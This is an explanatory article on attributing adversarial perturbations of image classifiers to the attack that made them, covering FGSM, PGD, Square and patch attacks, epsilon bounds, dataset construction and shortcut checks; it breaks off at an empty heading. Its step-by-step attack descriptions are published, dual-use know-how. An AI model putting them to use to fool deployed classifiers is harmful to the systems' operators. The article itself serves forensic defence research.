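# Training a neural network to name the attack and the size bound behind an adversarial perturbation

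## Adversarial perturbations, attack algorithms and the epsilon bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "banana" or "toaster". Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in 2013, and researchers have since published many algorithms that compute the alteration. These algorithms work in different ways and can leave different patterns in the image, so it may be possible to identify the algorithm from the pattern. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a second neural network to identify both the algorithm and the limit the attacker had set on the size of the alteration.

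The victim model is the model under attack. If x is the original image and x′ the attacked one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. An attack algorithm is the procedure that computes δ. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of a successful attack, which has three conditions: the victim model's highest-scoring class for x′ is not the correct class, the size of δ is at most some number ε (epsilon), and every pixel of x′ has a legal brightness. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular class that the attacker chose in advance.

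### Measuring a perturbation

The definition needs a measure of size, and two are common. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images. Take a greyscale image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and two different attacks on it:

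| Pixel | Original | After attack A | Change | After attack B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | +4 | 104 | +4 |
| 2 | 150 | 147 | −3 | 146 | −4 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 204 | +4 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 46 | −4 |

Both perturbations have an L∞ norm of 4, but their L2 norms are √(16 + 9) = 5 for attack A and √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8 for attack B.

The epsilon bound is a ceiling on one of these norms, set by the attacker before the attack runs. Raising it makes the attack more likely to succeed but the change easier to see. Bounds on the L∞ norm usually appear as fractions such as 4/255 because an ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 before feeding them to a network. One step of brightness then becomes 1/255, and four steps become 4/255, or about 0.016. Goodfellow,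 Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit storage discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) drop the denominator and write ε = 8 in their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Bounds on the L2 norm are plain numbers such as 0.5, and their scale differs from that of L∞ bounds because the L2 norm adds up changes over the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and changing every one by a single brightness step gives an L2 norm of about 1.5. An L2 norm of 0.25, spread evenly, is about a sixth of a step per value, which rounding to whole steps would remove. Real L2 perturbations are uneven, so parts of them survive rounding. An L∞ bound of 0.5 is very large. Mądry and colleagues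 note that an attacker with slightly more than that could turn any picture into a uniform grey.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim model's internals, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. The gradient gives, for each value in the image, the rate at which the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) changes as that value increases. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and generally needs many more queries to be as effective.

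*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019) distinguishes black-box attackers by their access to the victim model: some can read its score for every class, some can read only the final label, and some cannot query it at all. An attacker with little access may have to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the victim model.

Assion and colleagues also describe every attack as an optimisation problem and a method for searching for its solution. This description is useful here because a perturbation can carry traces of either the problem or the search method. Two attacks may solve the same problem with different search methods, or use nearly the same method under different norms.

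### Attacks with a fixed epsilon

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack in common use. It takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the victim model's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value in the image moves up or down by exactly ε, except the few whose gradient is zero or that are already close to black or white.

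Such a crude step works because small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step raises the output by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm stays at ε. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the step with ε = 0.25 caused a simple classifier to misclassify 99.9% of images.

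Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set it out as a two-part loop: move in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step size α, then project δ back into the allowed region if it has left. For the L∞ norm this becomes

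δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g)), with every entry clipped to the range from −ε to ε,

where g is the gradient at the current attacked image. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image. For the L2 norm the step keeps the gradient's proportions:

δ ← project(δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂), where projecting means shrinking δ to length ε if it has grown longer.

Both step rules follow the steepest direction, but under different norms, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives a closed form for each. If the gradient over four pixels is (12, −4, 3, 0), the L∞ step is α times (1, −1, 1, 0) and the L2 step is α times (0.92, −0.31, 0.23, 0). The L∞ step changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, while the L2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the two versions of PGD produce perturbations with different distributions of values.

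In their CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of size 2 under a bound of 8, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region and move along it. They also started each run from a random point inside the region. For the same image, different starting points led to perturbations that were about as far apart as two random points in the region but caused nearly equal loss. A network that learns to recognise PGD therefore has to pick up regularities that persist from run to run rather than depend on one fixed pattern.

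The Square attack needs no gradients. It is a black-box attack that reads the victim model's class scores and searches at random, and its L∞ version runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε for the whole square.
3. Query the victim model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, and discard it otherwise.
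4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop at the first success or when the queries run out.

Andriushchenko and colleagues set the schedule by the fraction of the image that a square covers, and they halve that fraction eight times over 10,000 queries. If the attacker starts at 5%, squares on a 224-pixel-wide image shrink from about 50 pixels a side to 3. Nearly every value in the finished perturbation is +ε or −ε, as with FGSM, but the values form blocks and stripes. The paper also describes an L2 version, which moves part of the perturbation from one window of the image to another so that the total length stays at ε.

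### Attacks without an epsilon

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a universal attack that replaces part of an image with a small, conspicuous picture. The perturbation is zero outside this patch and can be very large inside it, since the attack does not limit its strength. To make the patch, the algorithm pastes a trial version into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusts it by gradient descent to raise the average log-probability of a target class. The same patch then works on scenes the attacker has never seen. In a physical test, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

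Minimum-norm attacks also have no ε, in their case because they look for the smallest δ that changes the predicted label. FGSM, PGD and the Square attack take ε as a limit on the perturbation's size and look for the most damaging change within it.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, does this geometrically. Imagine a classifier with two classes whose output f(x) is positive for one and negative for the other, so that the boundary lies where f(x) = 0. If f were linear, the shortest way to the boundary would be a straight line at right angles to it, and a formula gives its length and direction. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and takes that step:

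r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

DeepFool then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it moves toward the boundary it estimates is nearest. It finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. On CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, DeepFool's perturbations had an L2 norm averaging 0.27% of the image's, compared with 3.5% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

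Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search into a single quantity to minimise. Their attack, usually abbreviated C&W, exists for several norms. The L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f measures how far the attack is from success. It is the highest raw score among the non-target classes minus the target's score, with a floor at −κ. When κ (kappa), the confidence, is zero, the target only has to outscore the other classes, while a larger κ makes the search extend the target's lead. The constant c balances f against the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the algorithm uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting changes are so fine that rounding to whole brightness steps can weaken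 the attack, and Carlini and Wagner add a repair search for those cases.

This affects what a second network can recover. The size of a fixed-ε perturbation reflects a number the attacker chose, whereas the size of a minimum-norm perturbation mostly reflects how close the image lay to the victim model's decision boundary. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) therefore try to recover ε for FGSM and PGD attacks but κ for C&W attacks.

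### Naming the attack as a classification task

Recovering the algorithm and its settings is an ordinary supervised-learning problem given many attacked images with known origins, which attack software can generate in any quantity. The input is the perturbation δ, an estimate of it, or the attacked image itself, and the label is an attack class, such as "PGD, L∞, ε = 4/255". The second network, here called the attack classifier, outputs a probability for every class. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

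Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of correct labels on images not used in training. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of classes, because random guessing is right more often when there are fewer of them. Guessing would be right about 5.9% of the time with the 17 classes that Nicholson and Emanuele use, and 0.33% of the time with the 300 in one of Guo and colleagues' tests.

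Only experiments can show whether the task is possible. Nicholson and Emanuele raise the concern that PGD and the Square attack, run on the same model with the same bound of 8/255, might produce indistinguishable perturbations. But images have so many adversarial examples near them that each algorithm might instead find its own kind. Defenders hope to use the label as forensic evidence, although Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, proved for linear models that attackers with different knowledge, abilities and aims can produce the same attack.

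Detecting an adversarial example is a separate problem from naming the attack that made it. Detection means deciding whether an input has been tampered with, which is already hard. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), a detector named AmI failed to catch C&W examples at its default setting. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) takes an adversarial example as given and tries to identify the algorithm that made it. A classifier whose labels are all attacks will assign one even to an untouched photograph, so the image must first be flagged by a detector or by a person who notices that the victim model's answer is plainly wrong.

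## Choosing the labels and building the training set

An attack classifier can only give the answers that its labels allow, so the first decision is what a label should record. Nicholson and Emanuele included the algorithm, the norm and the epsilon bound in each label. They ran four combinations of algorithm and norm at four bounds each and added one universal patch, which has no bound, for a total of 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 classes. The last column of the table uses simple arithmetic for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels to put all the attacks on one scale.

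| Attack | Norm | Bounds | Classes | L2 norm of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 4 | about 1.5, 3, 6, 12 |
| PGD | L∞ | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 4 | at most 1.5, 3, 6, 12 |
| Square | L∞ | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 4 | about 1.5, 3, 6, 12 |
| PGD | L2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 4 | at most 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Universal patch | none | none | 1 | no limit |

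The three L∞ attacks share the same four bounds, so the size of a perturbation narrows the answer to three classes, and the classifier has to use the pattern to tell them apart. If FGSM had run only at 8/255 and the Square attack only at 2/255, the classifier could have separated them by the largest change in the image, without learning anything about how either algorithm works.

The L2 classes are less well controlled for size. PGD perturbations at the largest L2 bound are only slightly bigger than FGSM perturbations at the smallest bound, and the other three L2 classes are fainter than any FGSM perturbation in the set. A classifier could so recognise many L2 attacks by their faintness alone. An L2 bound of about 6 would have given a fairer comparison with the L∞ attacks at 4/255.

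Making every bound a separate class is convenient, but the cross-entropy loss then penalises confusing a bound of 1/255 with 2/255 as heavily as confusing FGSM with a patch attack. The number of labels also multiplies with every extra setting, which is one reason to predict ε as a number instead.

### Running the attacks

The victim model was a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet without any defence against adversarial examples. Because all 17 classes use the same victim, differences between them come from the attacks and not from the model. Small perturbations also fool an undefended model often enough to fill the low-ε classes. However, the data contain no information about how the same attacks look against other models.

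The photographs came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet that Jeremy Howard made for quick experiments. It has ten easily recognised classes, such as church, golf ball and parachute. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images. A small collection is useful because some of the attacks are slow. PGD ran for 250 steps per image and needed a new gradient at each step, so eight PGD classes over 13,394 photographs take almost 27 million gradient computations. The Square attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. A much lower limit would have made it fail more often at the low bounds and left fewer examples in those classes.

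PGD's step size was 2.5ε/250, or one hundredth of the bound. Starting from the original image, PGD takes at least 100 steps to reach the edge of the allowed region, which leaves up to 150 for moving along it. Tying the step size to ε also keeps PGD's behaviour comparable across bounds. With a fixed step of 2/255 and a bound of 1/255, PGD would overshoot the bound at every step, and clipping would leave almost every value of the perturbation at the bound. The result would look much more like FGSM, and the classifier would be learning an effect of the chosen settings.

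Every photograph went through every attack setting, so a picture of a church can appear under any of the 17 labels, and its subject gives little help in guessing which one.

### Keeping only the attacks that work

Nicholson and Emanuele then discarded the failed attacks. These still leave perturbations that a network could learn to label, but an investigator would rarely have a reason to examine them because the victim model still gives the right answer.

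The filter should also exclude photographs that the victim model mislabels before any attack. Every model mislabels some, and an attack on one of these counts as a success whatever it does. The Square attack, for example, might stop after drawing its opening stripes. In *Walking on the Edge*, a study of fast attacks with small perturbations, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by counting only images that the victim model had labelled correctly beforehand.

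Filtering removes more images from some classes than from others. In an ImageNet test against the InceptionV3 network, Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM at several bounds and counted a success if any of them worked. FGSM fooled the network on only 88% of images, and it would do worse at a single small bound. Its iterative version, which is essentially PGD under the L∞ norm, fooled the network on all of them.

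The photographs that remain in a low-ε class are those that lay close to the victim model's decision boundary. If pictures of chain saws are easier to attack than pictures of churches, chain saws will be over-represented at 1/255, and the subject of the picture becomes a weak clue to ε. This could mislead a classifier that receives whole attacked images. It matters less for one that receives only δ, although perturbations often follow the outlines of the object.

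The effect is probably small in this dataset. Nicholson and Emanuele give between 5,750 and 6,700 training images per class, so the smallest class is only 14% smaller than the largest. A classifier that always chose the largest class would score at most 6.8%, barely better than random guessing. An attack that succeeds on a photograph at a small bound normally also succeeds at a larger one, so the low-ε and high-ε versions of an attack share most of their source images. Selection would be much stronger with a defended victim model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FGSM succeeded on only 44% of images against an adversarially trained InceptionV3.

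A cleaner experiment would keep only the photographs on which all 17 attacks succeed, so that every class contains the same photographs. But the dataset would be smaller and would contain only photographs that are easy to attack.

### Splitting by source image

Nicholson and Emanuele divided the photographs into training and test sets before running any attacks, so all versions of a photograph stayed in the same set.

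FGSM shows why the order matters. Its gradient does not depend on ε, so the perturbation at 2/255 is exactly twice the one at 1/255, except in pixels that are already close to black or white. If someone attacked all the photographs first and then shuffled the results into training and test sets, the training set might contain a church attacked by FGSM at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and the test set the same church at 2/255. A network could memorise the pattern of plus and minus signs for that church and name the attack correctly without learning anything about FGSM in general. With 17 versions of each photograph, nearly every test image would have another version of the same photograph in the training set, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

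Another part of the training data served as a validation set for early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving, before the network starts to memorise its training images. Using the test set to choose the stopping point would amount to tuning the network to the test. The validation images should also come from separate photographs, or the leak just described will return and make the network appear to improve when it is only memorising.

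The published sizes are not fully consistent. Nicholson and Emanuele report 124,156 training samples and 52,283 test samples, but 17 classes of at most 6,700 images each contain at most 113,900 images, which is at least 10,256 fewer than the training total. The training total may include validation images that the per-class figures leave out. A validation share of about 8% to 21% would account for the difference.

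The totals look plausible. If every attack had succeeded on every Imagenette photograph, there would be 160,973 training samples and 66,725 test samples. The reported numbers are 77% and 78% of those maximums, as expected if the study used Imagenette's own split and the filter removed about the same share from each set.

### Training the attack classifier

The attack classifier was also a ResNet50, with 17 outputs. Nicholson and Emanuele trained it with Adam, an optimisation method that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.01 and in batches of 128 images. One pass through all the training images takes 970 batches. The learning rate is ten times Adam's usual default, so anyone repeating the work may also want to try lower values.

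They trained four replicates of each classifier and reported the average accuracy with its spread. When they trained on attacked images instead of perturbations, accuracy averaged 54.84% with a spread of ±15.62 percentage points, so any single run could have been badly misleading. The spread reflects only random variation between training runs. All the replicates learned from attacks on one victim model and one set of photographs, and changing either could shift the results by more than the spread suggests.

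### Storing perturbations without erasing them

A dataset's file format determines whether it keeps the fractional brightness values that attack algorithms compute. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists JPEG, PNG and BMP among the formats that store integers, and TIFF and OpenEXR among those that can store floating-point numbers. Saving a dataset of attacked images as ordinary PNG files therefore rounds every perturbation to whole brightness levels.

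Rounding to whole levels barely changes FGSM and Square perturbations, because their bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels are already whole numbers. PGD under the L∞ norm produces intermediate values, which rounding would reduce to −1, 0 or +1 at a bound of 1/255.

The L2 attacks are the most exposed. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 × 3 image, a perturbation with L2 norm ε has a root-mean-square change of ε × 255 / √150,528 brightness levels, and a value needs a change of more than 0.5 levels to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens on average if the perturbation points in a random direction. Its values then follow a bell curve very closely, and the share beyond half a level is easy to compute. Applied to the four L2 bounds, their model gives:

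| L2 bound | Root-mean-square change, in levels | Values still changed after rounding | L2 norm after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 45% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 70% | 2.05 |

At the smallest bound, only about 350 of the 150,528 values would still differ from the original after rounding. At the larger bounds, rounding makes the perturbation slightly longer because it adds an error to each value. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding would remove less of the perturbation in the 0.25 class than the model predicts, but still a large part of it.

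Experiments confirm that rounding can undo small attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD under the L2 norm could fool InceptionV3 within a distance of 1 on 61% of images without rounding but on none with it, partly because rounding lengthened the perturbations. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes the same problem with ResNet-18. This network is so easily fooled that the perturbation is faint, and rounding destroys enough of it that the image may no longer be adversarial.

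Larger perturbations are much more likely to survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues attacked another InceptionV3 network, using small CIFAR-100 photographs, and rounded the results to the nearest pixel level. After rounding, the minimum-norm C&W attack succeeded on only 24% of images. PGD succeeded on 98%, but with a maximum change of 0.3, or about 76 levels, which is far above any bound in the 17-class design.

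Nicholson and Emanuele's results suggest that they kept floating-point values. In a follow-up test they added L2 bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and classifiers given the true perturbations still reached 97.18% accuracy. At a bound of 0.1, the root-mean-square change is less than 0.07 levels, and under the random-direction model, rounding erases the perturbation entirely. Such high accuracy would be surprising with rounded data, but it is not conclusive evidence, because real perturbations are uneven and some traces could have survived.

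Floating-point storage can also give a shortcut to a classifier that is supposed to work from the attacked image alone. If the original photograph contained only whole levels, any fraction in the attacked version must come from the attack. Rounding the attacked image and subtracting the result would then recover every change smaller than half a level exactly, which at an L2 bound of 0.25 means more than 99% of the values. This would not work on an ordinary image file found online. Resizing or cropping the originals with fractional arithmetic before the attack would remove the shortcut from the dataset too. There is no sign that Nicholson and Emanuele's classifiers used it. With estimates made by JPEG compression, they mislabelled most of the small L2 attacks in the follow-up test.

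Researchers building a dataset for real investigations should therefore round each attacked image, check that it still fools the victim model, and then compute δ from the rounded version. Discarding the images that fail this check would shrink the low-ε L2 classes, perhaps severely, but an attacker could send any of the remaining images as a file. Carlini and Wagner also counted an attack as successful only after rounding. Whichever format the researchers choose, they should report it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which attacks AI agents that operate computers, specifies that its adversarial images were saved as 8-bit PNG files before testing.

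## Classifying the true perturbation, and what gives each attack away

When Nicholson and Emanuele gave their attack classifier the true perturbations, it chose the right class out of 17 for 99.4% of the test set, compared with 5.9% for random guessing. The 99.4% is an average over four replicates with different random starting weights, and the standard deviation is 0.15 percentage points. On 52,283 test perturbations, that is about 314 mistakes. The smallest test class had about 2,400 perturbations, so even if every mistake fell in that class, the classifier would still label 87% of it correctly.

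This shows that perturbations from PGD and the Square attack can be told apart even when the attacks share a victim model and a bound. PGD under the L∞ norm and the Square attack make up eight of the 17 classes. If their perturbations looked the same at every bound, a classifier could only guess between the two attacks, and its overall accuracy could not exceed about 76%.

Nicholson and Emanuele describe using a neural network for this task as fighting fire with fire. Earlier research suggested that image classifiers are easy to fool partly because they rely on fine patterns that people hardly notice. A network with that sensitivity should be good at recognising such patterns when its input contains nothing else. Accuracy alone does not show which patterns the network uses, but the attack algorithms determine which patterns are present.

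### What each algorithm leaves in the perturbation

The table shows five invented perturbations of a 4-by-4-pixel greyscale image. The units are brightness levels, so a bound of 4/255 appears as 4. For the L2 attack, 4/255 is a bound on the L2 norm.

| Attack | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Largest change | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +4, −4, −4, +4 | −4, +4, −4, −4 | +4, +4, −4, +4 | −4, +4, +4, −4 | 4 | 16 |
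| PGD, L∞ | +4, −4, −1.2, +4 | −4, +2.64, −4, −4 | +0.4, +4, −4, +3.12 | −4, +4, +4, −4 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Square, L∞ | +4, −4, −4, +4 | +4, −4, −4, +4 | +4, +4, +4, +4 | +4, +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 16 |
| PGD, L2 | +0.1, −0.3, +0.4, −0.1 | −0.4, +2, −3, +0.5 | +0.2, −1, +1, −0.3 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Patch | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, +90, −60, 0 | 0, −35, +120, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 120 | 165 |

FGSM sets nearly every value in the perturbation to +ε or −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019) explain this geometrically in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the changes, and the L∞ bound confines the changes to a box. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every value is at one of its two limits, so FGSM moves to that corner in one step.

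At every step, PGD under the L∞ norm recomputes the gradient and moves a short way toward a new corner. In the 17-class dataset a step is ε/100, so a value that starts at zero needs 100 more steps in one direction than in the other to reach the bound. Values whose gradient keeps changing sign end up short of it.

The share of values at the bound depends on the images and on how long the attack runs. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence against a defended CIFAR-10 network at a bound of 8/255 and found most values at ±ε. They report similar results on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives counts for 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that relies heavily on a variant of PGD. At a bound of 4/255, 70% of the values were at ±ε on CIFAR-10 but 42% on ImageNet. Both shares are far below FGSM's, which is close to 100%.

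PGD can also leave a regular spacing between the values in δ. If it starts from the original image, every value is a multiple of the step size, which is 0.04 brightness levels at a bound of 4/255, except where a pixel reaches black or white. Starting from random noise removes this spacing, as does rounding to whole brightness levels. Many implementations start from noise, including PGD as described in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code. Nicholson and Emanuele list the number of steps and the step size but no random start, so the spacing may be present in their data. A classifier that relied on it would be recognising one choice of settings and could fail on PGD with a different step size.

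The Square attack produces almost the same set of values as FGSM, so only the arrangement of those values can distinguish the two. Square starts with vertical stripes, so every pixel initially has the same sign as the pixels above and below it in each colour channel. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because networks built from convolutional filters, small detectors that scan the image, are particularly sensitive to them. The attack then adds squares, which disturb this pattern very little. Each square has one sign throughout, so it can create vertical sign changes only along its top and bottom edges. In a 224 × 224 image, each channel has 49,952 pairs of vertical neighbours, and a square 50 pixels wide affects at most 100 of them, or 0.2%. Because the attack stops at its first success, images on which the network is easily fooled keep most of their stripes.

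The difference is visible even in arrays this small. In the Square example, 10 of the 12 pairs of vertical neighbours have the same sign, compared with 4 of 12 in the FGSM example. FGSM's signs follow the victim model's gradient, and nothing in particular makes them line up in columns.

PGD under the L2 norm produces very unequal values, because each step changes a pixel in proportion to its gradient. In the example, a single value of −3 accounts for 9/16 of the squared length. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe the same pattern in real L2 perturbations, which change some pixels a lot and many others very little.

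A patch attack leaves δ at zero everywhere outside the patch. Inside it, δ is the patch minus the photograph's original pixels, so the values vary between photographs even though the patch is the same. The patch's outline and the surrounding zeros stay recognisable.

These differences exist because the five attacks search in different ways or under different limits. Some other attacks are much more alike. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) points out that Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack amounts to PGD with a different loss function and has a similar effect. The shares and patterns described here might not distinguish two attacks that similar, and the 17-class dataset doesn't include such a pair.

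### Finding epsilon with a simple rule

The same properties suggest a way to find the bound without a neural network:

1. If most values in δ are exactly zero, the attack is a patch and has no bound.
2. If at least a tenth of the values share the largest magnitude, the attack used the L∞ norm, and that magnitude is ε.
3. Otherwise the attack used the L2 norm. Compute the L2 norm of δ and choose the smallest bound in the dataset that is at least as large.

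The rule correctly classifies all five examples in the table. It follows from the attacks' definitions and is not a published method. Nicholson and Emanuele report no such hand-written baseline, so the rule's accuracy on their data is unknown, but it should often work on unrounded perturbations.

For the L∞ attacks, the largest change equals ε if at least one of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by the full bound. FGSM and the Square attack change nearly all of the values by ε, and PGD probably changes a large share of them by that much. Keeping pixel values between black and white shrinks some changes, but it would hide ε only if it shrank every change that would otherwise reach the bound.

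The L2 attacks are less certain because PGD can stop short of its bound. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well inside the allowed region, making the effective bound much smaller than ε. The paper models PGD's path as a random walk to choose a better step size. Under this model, 250 steps of ε/100 would end only about 0.16ε from the starting point. Real gradients, however, tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, and a path that keeps roughly the same direction reaches the bound after about 100 steps.

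The spacing of the bounds also helps. Each L2 bound in the 17-class dataset is twice the one before, so the rule gives the right answer whenever PGD's perturbation is more than half the size of its bound. For the rule to tell a bound of 0.5 from one of 0.4, the perturbation would have to be more than 80% of the size of its bound. The network still did well, however, in the follow-up test with bounds this close together.

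Clipping at black and white shortens an L2 perturbation, but the classification stays correct unless the norm falls to half the bound or less. Rounding to whole brightness levels is a bigger problem. Under the random-direction model, it turns more than half of the values into zeros at every L2 bound except the largest (87% at a bound of 0.5), so the first step would misclassify these perturbations as patches. At the largest bound, 2, rounding lengthens the perturbation to about 2.05, so the third step finds no bound large enough.

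The rule makes part of the 99.4% much less surprising, because finding ε mostly means measuring δ when the original image is available. The rule does not explain how the network distinguishes FGSM, PGD and the Square attack, which share their L∞ bounds. Suppose the rule found every bound correctly and always recognised patches and L2 attacks, but chose at random among the three L∞ algorithms. With equal class sizes, it would correctly label every example from the five patch and L2 classes and a third of those from the other 12, for an accuracy of 9/17, or 53%. The remaining 46 percentage points of the network's accuracy have to come from the pattern of the perturbation.

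More rules might recover much of that difference. The share of values at the bound could separate PGD from FGSM, and the agreement between vertical neighbours could identify the Square attack. Comparing a neural network with these rules would show how much it adds when the true perturbation is available. The rules would be less useful to a defender who has only the attacked image, because they depend on exact values of δ.

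### Two checks for shortcuts

A classifier can score well by using a shortcut, a clue that happens to predict the label in one dataset but has little to do with how the attacks work. Nicholson and Emanuele looked for two such shortcuts.

Nicholson and Emanuele first asked whether the classifier might simply be measuring how noisy each image was. For every attacked image, they plotted the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, against the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, usually within small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. SSIM fell as MSE rose, and the attacks formed no obvious clusters. They concluded that image quality was a less likely explanation, but accepted that the plot did not rule it out.

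The attacks' definitions imply that MSE should follow the bound closely. If every value changes by ε, as in FGSM, the average squared change is ε², so the label almost determines FGSM's MSE. The table gives the expected values in squared brightness levels, ignoring clipping and rounding and assuming 224 by 224 pixel images.

| Attack | Smallest bound | Second bound | Third bound | Largest bound |
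|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and Square, L∞ | about 1 | about 4 | about 16 | about 64 |
| PGD, L∞ | at most 1 | at most 4 | at most 16 | at most 64 |
| PGD, L2 | at most 0.03 | at most 0.11 | at most 0.43 | at most 1.7 |

FGSM images should therefore form four groups, each with four times the MSE of the one before. Clipping spreads each group a little, but an image would fall to the next lower group only if clipping blocked the changes to three quarters of its values. The scale of the plot may explain why no clusters were visible. A patch that covers 5% of an image and typically changes values there by 100 levels has an MSE of about 500. On a linear axis that reached 500, all four FGSM groups would lie in the first 13%.

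The classifier probably uses the amount of noise to find ε, since the bound is part of the label and directly controls the noise, and this check cannot rule that out. More importantly, image quality may also give away the algorithm. FGSM and the Square attack have nearly the same MSE at each bound, so only SSIM could separate them on this plot. Even a complete overlap would rule out only MSE and SSIM as clues, because FGSM and PGD could have similar scores and still differ in how many values are at the bound.

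A better test would remove size from the data. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, tried this by grouping attacked images by amount of change and comparing attacks within each group. The groups contained too many examples of some attacks and too few of others, and the test was inconclusive. Another option is to divide every perturbation by its largest change and train a classifier to name only the algorithm. After this scaling, FGSM perturbations at different bounds are nearly identical, so high accuracy would have to come from the pattern.

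The second check concerned the wrong labels that the attacks cause. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so PGD might tend to turn a fish into an airplane while the Square attack turned it into a truck. If δ showed traces of the new class, the attack classifier could learn to recognise airplanes and trucks instead of algorithms. Nicholson and Emanuele compared the wrong labels that PGD and the Square attack produced under the L∞ norm, for every class of photograph and every bound, and found very similar distributions. Both attacks most often turned the tench, a freshwater fish, into another fish, the barracouta (ImageNet label 389). The victim model's decision boundaries seem to determine the mistake, regardless of the attack.

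This is stronger evidence because it compares two algorithms with the same norm and bounds, when the classifier most needs to rely on the pattern. But the comparison leaves out FGSM, PGD under the L2 norm and the patch. A universal patch usually has a fixed target class, so its wrong labels would identify it, although its shape already does. An experiment can also avoid the problem from the start. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) used targeted attacks and chose each target at random from the 999 wrong ImageNet labels.

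### Earlier studies

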